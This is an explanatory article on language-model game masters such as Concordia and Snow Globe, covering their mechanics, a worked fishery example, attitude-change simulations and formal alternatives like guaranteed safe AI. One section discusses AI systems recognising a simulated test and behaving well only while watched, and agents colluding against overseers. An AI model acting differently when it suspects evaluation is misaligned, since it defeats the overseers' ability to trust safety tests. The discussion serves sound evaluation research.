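# Language-model game masters as informal models of multi-agent worlds

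## How a language-model game master runs a simulated world

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many actors each follow their own rules, while a researcher observes the overall result of their interactions. In a generative agent-based model, a large language model replaces the hand-written rules. The software gives the language model a description of who an actor is and what has happened to it, and the language model writes what the actor does next. In some of these simulations, a language model also controls the surroundings. This language model, together with any code attached to it, is the game master. It receives a description in ordinary English of what each actor is trying to do, and it determines what happens as a result.

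The best-known software for the purpose is Concordia, a library from Google DeepMind. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a tool for social science and for testing digital services on simulated users. On the package page for Google DeepMind's *Concordia*, the developers now also list AI safety and ethics among its uses. Safety researchers would like to watch AI agents deal with one another in a situation before anyone places real agents in it. How far they can trust what they watch depends a good deal on the game master, because its decisions become facts for all the other agents in the simulation. In 2023 Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote that researchers had no agreed standard for judging when the results of such simulations carry over to the real world.

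### From hand-written rules to a game master

Programmers of classic agent-based models have to write out everything an actor can do. An actor in a fishing model may choose how many tonnes to catch, but it cannot apologise, make a threat or propose a cooperative unless someone has coded that option. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that this has kept the models abstract. Models seldom combine research on how people actually make decisions with research on institutions and shared resources, although both affect how a fishery or forest fares. Language models add rough common sense, the ability to talk, and broad knowledge of how people behave in given roles. They also bring in stereotypes from their training text, which Vezhnevets and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

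If actors can attempt anything, the simulated world must be able to respond to anything. Concordia's solution is based on tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which each player controls one character and says what that character tries to do. Another participant, the game master, narrates the world, speaks for all the other characters and tells the players the result of each attempt. Dice, written rules and notes on paper constrain the story. For instance, a character has a number of health points and dies when they run out.

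Concordia keeps this division of labour. The players are language-model agents inside the simulated world. A player produces an attempted action, a text stating what it tries to do, and the game master responds with an event statement, which states what happened. Grounded variables are the counterpart of the health points. They are quantities, such as money or votes, that the simulation records explicitly and checks. The experimenter chooses them for each experiment. Vezhnevets and colleagues call maintaining these variables the game master's most important responsibility. The game master also keeps the state of the world consistent, tells players what they can observe, decides the effects of actions, and settles what happens when several players' actions conflict. One example that came with the library simulates a mayoral election in an invented town, with five players. Two of them run for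 office, and a third spreads disinformation about one of the candidates. The grounded variables for such an election would be the votes.

### A shared fishery

A smaller case makes the mechanism easier to check by hand. Two fishers, Ana and Ben, share a stock of 100 tonnes of fish and have agreed on a quota of 10 tonnes each per season. Whatever they leave in the water grows by 25% before the next season, up to a ceiling of 100 tonnes. Write $x$ for the stock at the start of a season and $h_A$ and $h_B$ for what Ana and Ben land. As long as they land no more than there is, the stock at the start of the next season is

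$$x' = \min\{100,\; 1.25\,(x - h_A - h_B)\}.$$

If both keep to the quota, 80 tonnes stay in the water and the stock returns to 100. If both land 25 tonnes, 50 remain and the next season opens with 62.5. A second season like that leaves 12.5 tonnes, which grow back to about 15.6. Neither fisher can then land 25 tonnes, and something has to determine who gets the remainder. They need a quota because each fisher gains at once from an extra tonne and bears only part of the later loss.

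The formula is a transition rule that determines the next state of the world from the present state and the players' actions. An inspector at the quay records every landing in a ledger. The inspector is what role-players call a non-player character, whose words and choices come from the game master.

### One step, in order

Before the first season, the experimenter has to give Ana and Ben a past. In the 2023 version of Concordia, the language model expands a few biographical facts and traits into a backstory and then into a series of formative memories from different ages. Vezhnevets and colleagues had not yet tested whether players assigned a trait go on to show it.

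The memories go into the player's long-term memory, a growing collection of sentences. It soon becomes too long for a prompt, so Concordia uses an associative memory, which fetches the sentences closest in meaning to a query. The player's decisions draw on these memories through components, each of which maintains a short text about one aspect of the player, such as Ana's goals, her plan for the day or her finances. To update its text, a component searches the memory and has the language model summarise the results, or it runs ordinary code; a hunger component, for example, could count calories. The components' current texts make up the player's working memory. One of the simplest designs in the library has three components, which answer three questions that the organisation theorists March and Olsen thought people implicitly ask themselves: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person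 am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

The game master starts each round by putting the players in a random order. When Ana's turn comes, the game master updates its own components and sends her the part of each that she is allowed to see. From the location component, for example, she learns where she is but not where Ben is. She stores these observations. Her components' texts, joined in a fixed order, then form a prompt that ends with a question such as "What would Ana do in the next hour?" The experimenter can request free text, a choice from a list or a number. Her answer, for example "Ana takes her boat out and lands 10 tonnes," is her attempted action.

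The game master first passes the attempt to its own components, which may react before anything has happened. It then combines their texts into a description of the world and works through a chain of thought, a series of intermediate questions and answers that the language model writes out. This produces the event statement, such as "Ana returned at noon and unloaded 10 tonnes, which the inspector entered in the ledger." The statement goes into the game master's memory and counts as what happened for the rest of the run.

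Next, a Python component for each grounded variable updates its value if the event is relevant and restates it in English for later prompts. Here, the stock falls from 100 to 90. If Ana had tried to pay for fuel with money she did not have, the game master should have ruled the action invalid and told her so. Because the event statement is prose, the component must extract the figure 10 from it. Code can pass the number along directly if the experimenter asked Ana for one. If she answered in free text, the component probably has to query the language model, and the variable is then only as reliable as the model's reading of her answer.

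The last step is to give the players their observations. A component can check whether the event was visible to other players or affected them, so Ben, mending nets on the quay, learns what Ana unloaded, but would have learned nothing if he had been out at sea. Any component may also end the episode at this point. Depending on a setting, the clock advances after each player's turn or after the whole round. Even when a round counts as a single moment, the players act one after another, so with 15.6 tonnes left in the sea, the random order could decide who gets to fish. The 2023 version could also run the turns in parallel to save time, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warned that this often produced inconsistencies.

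When one activity needs finer detail than the rest, a component can start a second game master and temporarily hand control to it. In the 2023 report's example, a fishing village, the main clock moves an hour at a time. Whenever a player goes fishing, a nested game master with shorter time steps plays out the trip and returns its memories to the main game master.

### The four sampling equations

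Vezhnevets and colleagues summarize this loop in four equations. In each, $p$ is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over texts. The sign $\sim$ means that the text on the left is drawn at random from that distribution, the dot stands for the text to be drawn, and everything to the right of the vertical bar is the prompt. The subscript $t$ counts steps.

A player acts according to

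$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t)). \qquad (1)$$

Here $a_t$ is the attempted action and $\mathbf{z}_t = \{z_t^i\}_i$ is the working memory, with one text $z_t^i$ for each component $i$. The formatting function $f^a$ turns these texts into a prompt, in the simplest case by joining them end to end.

The components themselves change according to

$$z_{t+1}^i \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t)). \qquad (2)$$

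The player's long-term memory is $\mathbf{m}_t$, and $f^i$ builds the query for component $i$ from this memory and the current component texts. New observations $\mathbf{o}_t$ enter the memory as they arrive, so $\mathbf{m}_t = \mathbf{m}_{t-1} \cup \mathbf{o}_t$. A player may receive several observations between two actions, so $\mathbf{o}_t$ is a set of texts.

The game master replies to an attempted action with

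$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t), \qquad (3)$$

where $e_t$ is the event statement. The letter $\mathbf{z}_t$ now stands for the game master's component texts, which describe the world where a player's describe the player, and $f^e$ arranges them into a prompt next to the attempted action. The game master adds $e_t$ to its memory and updates its components by equation (2), just as a player does. It then issues observations:

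$$\mathbf{o}_{t+1}^i \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1})). \qquad (4)$$

Here the superscript $i$ indexes players, not components, so $\mathbf{o}_{t+1}^i$ is what player $i$ sees, and $f^o$ is the formatting function for that prompt. As printed, the right-hand side is the same for every player, but in the code a function takes the player's name and returns only the part of the state meant for that player. If the game master judges that a player did not notice the event, the player receives nothing.

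Much of what the equations describe is a single operation, a language model continuing a prompt. Vezhnevets and colleagues remark that (1) and (2) are not fundamentally different, since a text becomes an action when the game master treats it as one. Because (3) is a random draw, two runs from the same starting point can diverge at the first event statement.

The notation has no separate equation for grounded variables, which are part of the game master's $\mathbf{z}$. A component that applies the regrowth formula calculates its result instead of sampling it. Other components can use differential equations or finite-state machines, provided they can express their state in words. The notation therefore does not specify how much of the transition rule is language model and how much is code. An experimenter could have the game master estimate regrowth without a formula, or have it only narrate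 numbers that a fish-stock model has already calculated.

### Version 2: entities, components and engines

In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the library on a pattern common in video-game software. An entity is a name with components attached, and everything the entity can do comes from those components. The players and the game master are all entities, and an entity may also represent a company, a government agency or a court.

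Software can make two main calls on an entity, "observe" and "act". On an observe call, each component processes the incoming text. On an act call, any number of context components supply text, and exactly one acting component combines it into a single action. The components can then respond to that action. To test whether a different way of deciding would change Ben's behavior, a researcher can replace his acting component and leave his memories, goals and finances unchanged.

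The redesign also moved the simulation loop out of the game master. In 2023 the game master advanced the clock and ran the episode itself. In version 2 a separate engine requests actions from entities and passes them to the game master, which determines their outcomes. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), which ran a public contest on Concordia in 2024, announced the release in August 2025. It noted that clocks had become optional, that prefabs (ready-made bundles of components) had replaced the older "factories", and that users could now save a simulation partway through.

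Vezhnevets and colleagues describe three kinds of engine, and the choice among them changes the strategic problem Ana and Ben face, even though the fish regrow at the same rate under all three. Under a sequential engine they take turns, in an order that the designer sets or the game master generates, so Ben may learn that Ana has landed 25 tonnes before he decides how much to catch. A simultaneous engine collects both attempts within the same step, as in a market where traders submit their orders together, so each fisher has to guess what the other will do. An asynchronous engine lets either of them act at any moment and is intended for settings such as social media.

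Components in version 2 still mix Python with calls to a language model, and designers can still choose the mix. They can let the game master invent events freely or restrict it tightly with hard-coded limits. Vezhnevets and colleagues expect this choice to depend on whether the user wants a fair test of AI systems, a good story, or a faithful model of some part of reality. These purposes can conflict. For example, a dramatic collapse of the fishery may make the story better but the forecast less accurate.

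The current release of Concordia is 2.4.0, according to Google DeepMind's package page. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) describes a web interface for building Concordia simulations without code. The builder keeps the library frozen at 2.4.0, with two small patches to the game master. It offers 15 types of game master, lets the user choose a separate language model for the role, and accepts grounded variables that are numbers, categories, percentages or yes-no values. After a run, a language model reconstructs the history of these variables from the simulation's log. That history is an interpretation of the story, so it is less reliable than a ledger that code kept and checked during the run.

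### The same world as a stochastic game

Game theorists have a standard mathematical model for several agents who act under uncertainty while each sees only part of the situation, the partially observable stochastic game. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, used it to define the environments of the Concordia Contest. In this 2024 competition, entrants submitted language-model agents that had to find opportunities for mutual gain among unfamiliar partners, and the agents had most trouble where they needed to persuade others or enforce norms. An environment with $n$ players is a tuple

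$$E = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{A}, p \rangle.$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world. $\mathcal{A} = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$ is the set of joint actions, where $A_i$ contains everything that player $i$ can do, and $\mathcal{O} = O_1 \times \dots \times O_n$ is the corresponding set of joint observations. The transition function

$$p: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{O})$$

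takes the present state and everyone's actions and returns a probability for each combination of next state and observations; $\Delta(X)$ denotes the set of all probability distributions over a set $X$. (This $p$ is a different object from the language model $p$ in the sampling equations.) A player's policy gives the probabilities of its next action after any history of its own observations and actions. It cannot depend on the state directly, because the player never sees the state.

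The usual definition also includes a reward function for each player, which assigns a number to what happens. Smith and colleagues leave rewards out of the environment and score an agent separately, by the proportion of agents in the simulated group that play cooperative strategies together.

For the fishery, a modeller can specify every symbol. A state consists of the ledger and a fish stock between 0 and 100 tonnes. An action is a number of tonnes to land. Ana observes her own catch and the ledger, but not the stock. The transition function is the regrowth formula, which assigns probability 1 to a single next stock.

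In a Concordia simulation, the game master acts as the transition function. It also holds the state, which Vezhnevets and colleagues locate in its memory and in the values of the grounded variables. One application of the transition function corresponds to a whole round of play, which includes the random order of turns, an event statement for each attempted action, the component updates and the observations. The sets are enormous, since $A_i$ contains any English text that a player might write and $\mathcal{S}$ contains every possible content of the game master's memory. Nobody has written the transition function down, and it is too large to print as a table. Researchers can only sample from it, so to estimate the probability of an outcome they have to run the same step many times and count how often that outcome occurs.

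### An action that no rule mentions

As long as Ana and Ben only land fish, the formula and a careful game master can give exactly the same stock. Late in the first season, when each has landed 10 tonnes and 80 are left in the water, Ben tries something else. The trace, the full record of states, actions and events in a run, might then contain these texts.

| Part of the trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Ben's attempted action | "Ben offers to repair the inspector's boat for free if he can land another 15 tonnes tonight without an entry in the ledger." |
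| Event statement | "The inspector, whose boat has leaked since spring, agrees. After dark Ben unloads 15 tonnes, and the ledger stays shut." |
| Observation for Ben | "The inspector accepts your offer. You have landed 15 tonnes off the record." |
| Observation for Ana | "From your house you see a lamp on the quay, later than usual." |

The formal game has no next state for this turn. Ben's offer is not a number of tonnes, so it is not in his set of actions, and the modeller would have had to anticipate bribery or reject the move. The game master continues without difficulty by inventing a leaking boat and a corruptible inspector, and it gives Ana a clue that she may or may not follow up. It could also have written that the inspector refused and reported Ben to the harbour office. Equation (3) gives each continuation some probability, but no code or written rule specifies what those probabilities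 should be.

| Variable (tonnes) | Before Ben's turn | Inspector agrees | Inspector refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish left in the water | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| Ana's landings in the ledger | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben's landings in the ledger | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Next season's stock, from the fish left in the water | – | 81.25 | 100 |
| Next season's stock, from the ledger | – | 100 | 100 |

The last two rows depend on whether the stock component subtracts what the fishers caught or what the inspector wrote down, a detail that an experimenter could easily overlook. The choice makes no difference while every landing is recorded in the ledger, but once the inspector agrees to Ben's offer, the two versions of the component differ by 18.75 tonnes. If the component reads the ledger, it reports a full stock of 100 tonnes at the start of the second season, even though the game master's memory still contains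 a sentence about 15 tonnes of fish that came ashore at night.

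## The case for leaving the world to a language model

The case for letting a language model run the world rests mainly on moves like Ben's bribe, which the formal game could not represent. It also could not represent a rumour that Ana is cheating, a promise to share next year's catch, or a custom that nobody fishes on the day of a funeral. Any of these could decide whether the quota holds, and a game master can rule on all of them because each can be described in a sentence.

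Joel Leibo, Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues, several of whom also built Concordia, state this claim in general form in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They define a linguistic multi-actor environment as a world in which everything that players observe or do is text. They regard it as fully general because words can describe any situation or action, as stage directions describe gestures and dress. Mathematically, it is a partially observable stochastic game without the rewards, which they call a controlled Markov process.

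They leave the transition rule open, because the effect of a free-text action depends entirely on how someone builds the environment. The format therefore guarantees that Ben can make his offer and receive an answer, but the answer may not resemble what a real inspector would do.

### Choosing without a reward function

The argument about payoffs goes deeper than the one about actions. In a rational-choice theory, a person lists the options, works out their consequences and takes the option with the highest expected value:

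$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s').$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and the utility function $U$ assigns each of these states a number. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) object in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that the modeller has to supply $U$ from outside. The modeller must represent much of social life with a few numbers, has little evidence for choosing them, and can reverse the result by slightly changing their order.

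Ben's bribe shows how. Suppose he values each tonne of fish at 1 and Ana's trust at $c$, and that half the time she finds out and he loses that trust. Ignoring the cost of the boat repair, the extra 15 tonnes are worth the risk if $15 > c/2$, that is, if $c$ is below 30. Raising $c$ from 29 to 31 therefore changes his choice from always offering the bribe to never offering it, although nobody can measure $c$ that precisely.

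Leibo and colleagues start instead from March and Olsen's idea that people ask themselves what a person like them does in such a situation. They liken this to a language model completing a text. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. The prompt includes her memories that she is hungry and likes apples, and ends by asking what she does next. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple, and the software never calculates what the apple is worth to her. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the banana becomes more likely. A memory that apples are forbidden would probably have more influence than Bob's request, and it would come up in many other situations too. If a plate replaces the banana, Alice does not eat the plate, even without a memory that plates are inedible, because the language model already has that knowledge in its weights.

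Incentives still matter on this account. A player prompted to maximise quarterly profits will tend to take actions that raise them, because business writing tends to continue that way. Leibo and colleagues treat weighing consequences as one procedure among several, which people learn and some communities enforce. Economists, for example, will probably reject a paper that violates the axioms of expected utility. Skilled people elsewhere do without this procedure. The Hadza hunt most of their meat with bows, yet their expert bow makers did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most of those interviewed justified their choices by custom.

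The account also covers behaviour that is hard to explain with a fixed utility function. Someone who preferred rock music last year but now prefers electronic music has new memories and different company, so the same prompt gets a different answer. The account also covers norms that have no material consequence. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes a bloody religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three, in which dissenters accepted persecution rather than conform.

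Leibo and colleagues conclude from this that pattern completion explains everything rational-choice theories explain, with one mechanism and no utility function, and is therefore the simpler theory. This understates the theory's complexity, because that one mechanism is a network trained on a vast record of human behaviour. A theory that can accommodate almost any behaviour also needs some further test. The modeller still influences the outcome, too. A single sentence about Bob changed Alice's choice, just as a small change in $c$ changed Ben's. But with a language model, the modeller can state considerations, such as the funeral custom, that are hard to turn into numbers.

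Leibo and colleagues also say the theory is mainly about norms among strangers, and they grant that theories of repeated games may be especially useful for friends, family and co-workers. Ana and Ben, who meet on the same quay every season, are closer to the second group.

### Invention in Snow Globe

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, came to a similar position from wargaming. A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions about a realistic problem, such as a war, a disaster or a technical failure. In the 1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed rival versions of a Cold War game. The mathematicians' version was quantitative, with a fixed set of moves and rules for their consequences. In the social scientists' qualitative version, players said in their own words what they would do, and they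 could do anything possible in real life. Game theory and computer simulation could automate quantitative games, but nothing comparable existed for qualitative games until language models arrived.

Hogan and Brennen's open-source system, Snow Globe, has a game master called the control. Each player receives the history of the game and a written persona, and is asked what it does in response. Several players can form a team, whose leader merges their plans into one. The control then combines all the plans into a narrative of what happens over the next month, or whatever period the designer sets. The history is a list of texts, and the designer can withhold information from some players by giving them incomplete copies. Humans can take over any role, including the control's.

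Important events in a crisis often come from people whom no player represents, such as rioters or terrorists. Hogan and Brennen expected such events to be hard to produce, but they only had to add "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt. They also argue that a model that never hallucinated would cause more problems than it solved, although engineers usually treat hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, as a defect. In an open-ended wargame, no document records what follows from a plan that a player has just thought of, so the control has to invent the consequences.

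Hogan and Brennen are right that an open-ended game needs invention. A game master that could only repeat its prompt would never have given the inspector a leaking boat. But they also report that the game master sometimes makes up plans for the players and narrates them. In the fishery, it might write that Ana joined Ben's scheme when she had never said she would. The same ability produces both the useful inventions and the harmful ones. Hogan and Brennen want creativity that is well grounded, but the game's need for invention doesn't show that a model's inventions are. Whether those inventions are likely events or just good storytelling is a separate question, which human wargamers also face when they adjudicate.

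Hogan and Brennen tested whether personas affected outcomes by simulating a dispute over a province between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia. "Dove" leaders were to avoid war at all costs, while "hawk" leaders were to pursue their national aims even if this meant starting one. They ran each combination 20 times, with a single move covering a year. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, 4 times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. An earlier study of a quantitative wargame had concluded that language models took too little account of players' backgrounds. Hogan and Brennen present their result as evidence that open-ended games can show the effect of those backgrounds.

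They caution against taking the raw probabilities seriously. With 20 runs each, a gap as large as the one between 1 and 4 would appear by chance about a third of the time. The rise to 14 is much too large to be chance, but the hawks' personas had already mentioned starting a war. The experiment shows that instructions to players affect the outcome, but it cannot show whether real leaders with those aims would fight as often.

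Speed is part of the appeal. Snow Globe ran a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute on a consumer graphics card, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more. A researcher can therefore study many versions of a crisis instead of one.

### Three purposes that pull apart

A fair test, a good story and a faithful model call for different amounts of invention. In their 2025 paper on the redesign of Concordia, Vezhnevets and colleagues adapt a classification of tabletop games to describe the users who want each one. The Evaluationist wants to find out which AI systems perform better, and needs equal starting conditions, clear scores and repeatable procedures. The Dramatist wants a compelling story, and might let a villain know about third-act events that the hero cannot foresee. The Simulationist wants a small world where causes work as they do in the real one,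 so that its predictions hold up against real outcomes. Some users only want to generate training data for other AI systems, but Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that such data always serves one of these three aims.

They admit that no single scenario can serve all three equally well. When the inspector answers Ben, an Evaluationist comparing two AI systems in Ben's role would want the inspector to treat both alike. A Dramatist would want the lamp on the quay to lead to a confrontation, and a Simulationist would want the inspector to accept about as often as real inspectors do. Vezhnevets and colleagues compare Concordia to a general game engine. A designer can use such an engine to build a puzzle or a shooting game but would struggle to build both in one product, so each scenario needs a primary purpose.

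The case for open-endedness is weaker when the goal is to compare AI systems. The freedom that lets a Simulationist include bribery also makes a comparison noisier, because one system may meet a corrupt inspector and its rival an honest one. Snow Globe's request for unexpected consequences helps people rehearse for surprises, but an Evaluationist would have to average over them or remove them.

### Replaying classic experiments on attitude change

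*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) takes a Simulationist approach, applying Concordia to three psychological theories of why people revise their opinions to fit what they have done. Festinger held that contradictions among a person's thoughts cause discomfort, which the person relieves by changing one of them. Aronson restricted this to contradictions that threaten people's view of themselves as moral or competent. Bem proposed, without appealing to discomfort, that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. The theories often predict the same results, and none is precise enough to run as a program.

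Matyas and colleagues turned each theory into a sequence of questions that a player answers before acting. The Festinger player lists its current attitudes and beliefs and looks for a contradiction. If it finds an important one, it generates three ways to resolve it, picks the most plausible and stores the result as a new thought. The Aronson player follows the same steps, but only for threats to its self-image. The Bem player uses March and Olsen's three questions. A "Minimal" player had no such sequence. All the players ran on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a Google language model.

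The players went through three well-known experiments:

- In Brehm's experiment of 1956, participants rated consumer goods, chose one of two to keep and then rated them again. The chosen item rose more when the choice had been hard.
- In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment of 1959, participants did a dull task and then accepted money to tell someone else that it was fun. Those who received little money later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received a lot. Matyas and colleagues raised the original payments of \$1 and \$20 to \$5 and \$200.
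- Comer and Laird's experiment of 1975 told some participants that they would have to eat a dead earthworm, and let them wait. When the experimenter then offered them a harmless task in its place, most still ate the worm.

Each simulated condition had 50 runs.

| Result | Original study | Festinger player | Aronson player | Bem player | Minimal player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating of chosen item, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
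| Change in rating of chosen item, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.5 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of dull task, small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of dull task, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Ate the worm after expecting to have to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm when free to choose from the start | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

The three theory-based players reproduced the direction of every effect, and the Minimal player reproduced almost none of them. Some of the theory-based players' behavior still differed from that of people. The Bem player's opinion of its chosen item fell after an easy choice, whereas people's had risen, and about a fifth of the Festinger and Aronson players ate a worm that nobody in the original study had volunteered to eat.

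Matyas and colleagues got these results only after a long series of adjustments. Early players turned the dull task into meditation or an exercise in concentration, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it "tedious and somewhat boring". The players did not reliably see \$5 as little money or \$200 as a lot, and many helped the experimenter out of kindness whatever the payment. The researchers added further memories of how to regard the sums, and even of having agreed to the request. In the rating experiment, some players distrusted corporations, worried about surveillance or criticised capitalism, so the researchers redefined desirability as net usefulness and added a memory that the participant had no ethical concerns about the study.

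The worm caused other trouble because some players objected to it on grounds of animal welfare or research ethics, while others were keen to try it. This was partly because every player had started the day in the library, which led many of them to think like academics. Matyas and colleagues then let each player start somewhere that suited its character, and presented the waiting period as part of the protocol.

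Matyas and colleagues also added an exercise in which participants first write about a value that matters to them. This exercise reduces attitude change in humans but increased it in the early simulations, because the players then noticed conflicts between their values and the experiment. The Festinger and Bem players showed the human pattern only when the chosen value suited the task, so the researchers fixed values such as helpfulness in advance. The Aronson player showed the human pattern with unrelated values too.

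Matyas and colleagues call this work stabilisation and consider it part of the method. They think it uncovers conditions the original theories left unstated, such as the trust that participants in the 1950s placed in an experimenter. That is a fair claim about clarifying theories. They do not present the results as precise empirical fits, and they say it is still necessary to vary the wording systematically and remove reasoning steps.

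The study is weak evidence that such simulations can predict behaviour. Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting theirs until the known effects appeared, and a researcher simulating a crisis that has never happened would not know when to stop. The Festinger player's instructions even included the observation that people usually rationalise what they have done, which is close to the result under study. But the same memories did not produce the effects in the Minimal player, so the sequences of questions clearly contributed to them.

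The study also bears on the complaint about payoffs. The modeller still wrote, in English, a memory that \$5 is a very small sum, which partly replaces a utility function. Consistent with the argument from expressiveness, the language model brought in considerations that no modeller had listed, but most were unwanted here and the researchers removed them by hand. The game master had little room to invent, because the scenes followed a laboratory protocol and its instructions fixed how the next participant, Bob, should react. The results therefore mainly concern players and provide little evidence about open-ended adjudication.

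### When the players are the systems under study

Much of the difficulty in that study arose because a language model had to stand in for a person. Safety researchers can often avoid this, since the players in their simulations can be the AI systems that concern them. If a company plans to let purchasing agents negotiate with one another, a researcher can put the same agents into a simulated market. The agents need not resemble human buyers, so it does not matter whether people really ask themselves March and Olsen's questions. The Evaluationist purpose is the closest to this use. Swapping components, as Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest, can help to trace why an agent fails at a negotiation.

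The argument works only if the player is the system that people will use, including the software around the language model. In the worm experiment, the same Gemma 2 model never ate the worm in runs without a sequence of questions, but ate it in 60 to 86% of runs with one. Results for a model inside Concordia's components may therefore not hold for the same model inside a company's own software. The game master still has to imitate any humans in the scenario, so an AI system in Ben's place would be bargaining with a language model's imitation of an inspector.

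A more serious objection is that the AI system may recognise the simulation as a test and behave differently. It might keep to the quota because it expects examiners to be watching, then take the extra fish once it manages a real fishery. Concordia can make the test very easy to recognise. In the attitude-change study, every player's prompt began with the statement that this was a social science experiment, structured like Dungeons & Dragons, on how well the model plays a character. No condition omitted this statement, so its effect cannot be determined from the study.

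Vezhnevets and colleagues raised a related problem in 2023. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Language models are trained on many papers about this game, so their choices in it may simply reflect those papers. Many researchers think the experiment can still be valid if it uses a different story with the same incentives. A new story hides which game it is, but a model may still detect that the scenario is fictional.

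Researchers can make the fiction less obvious. Concordia's game master can connect to real applications, so an agent could receive the emails and calendar entries it would see at work instead of a narrator's description. The events behind those emails would still be invented, and a model might detect inconsistencies. Researchers could also run the same scenario with and without signs of a test. Any change in behaviour would give an estimate of how much those signs matter, although the model could still react to signs the researchers overlooked.

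Another reply is that comparisons between AI systems can be useful even if all of them suspect they are being tested. That holds only if suspicion affects them about equally. Otherwise, the system best at spotting tests could receive the best safety score.

Bad behaviour in a simulation is more informative than good behaviour because it at least shows that the agents can behave that way. If two agents hide landings from the inspector, researchers have something to investigate under more realistic conditions. But the agents may only have been playing the villains that the story seemed to call for, especially when the prompt compares the exercise to Dungeons & Dragons.

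## The case for models with formal semantics

An AI system that recognises a simulation can behave well for as long as the simulation lasts, and repeating the simulation does not expose it. Some safety researchers therefore want a model of the world with formal semantics, a mathematical account of what each expression in the model means. With such a model, they could prove that a bad outcome does not occur in any run, including runs nobody has tried.

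### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of this position. It argues that AI systems as critical as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict, and that tests alone cannot show that a system meets them. A test predicts behaviour in use only if the inputs in use are similar to those in the test. A system that looks for signs of a test breaks this assumption, and people can also break it by changing how they act around the system. For example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate may stop holding once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

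Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system satisfies the specification in the world model, and it produces a certificate that others can audit.

In the formal definition, the AI system is a policy $\pi$, and the world model is a function

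$$m: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(\mathcal{O} \times \mathcal{S})),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ stands for "a set of". The transition function of a stochastic game returns one probability distribution over next states and observations, while $m$ returns a set of them. The set expresses Knightian uncertainty, the kind to which nobody can attach probabilities. A modeller who has no idea how often Ben cheats can put every catch he might land into the set, and the verifier has to check them all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because they doubt that a model of it could be both accurate and readable.

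The specification $\psi(\pi, m)$ is a number between 0 and 1. For the fishery, it could be the lowest probability that enough fish remain, across everything that $m$ allows. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety they would provide. World models run from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. A language-model game master fits the description of Level 1, a trained black-box simulator. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. On the specification scale, a rule written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI is at Level 2 of 7. For verifiers, strong guarantees start at Level 8 of 10, where the developer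 at least knows how much of the state space remains unchecked. If a researcher lets a game master run the world and asks another language model whether anyone came to harm, the study is near the bottom of all three scales.

### Three ways to write down a world with several players

The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI contains only one policy, so all other agents are part of the environment. Studying collusion or oversight requires a model that represents each agent separately, and three kinds of formal model do this.

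*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) uses concurrent game structures, which have a finite set of states and a finite list of moves for each player in each state. A transition function takes the current state and one move from each player and returns the next state. A labelling lists the basic propositions true in each state, such as "the stock is at least 40 tonnes". Alternating-time temporal logic is a language for describing what players can bring about in such a structure. The formula $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle\,\varphi$ means that the players in group $A$ have strategies that make $\varphi$ true whatever the other players do.

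The logic can therefore express whether overseers can keep a system safe against uncooperative agents, and whether colluding agents can force a bad outcome. An older logic could state that a processor will always be able to read a memory cell if the other processors cooperate. Alur and colleagues can require in their logic that the processor gets access even if the others do not cooperate.

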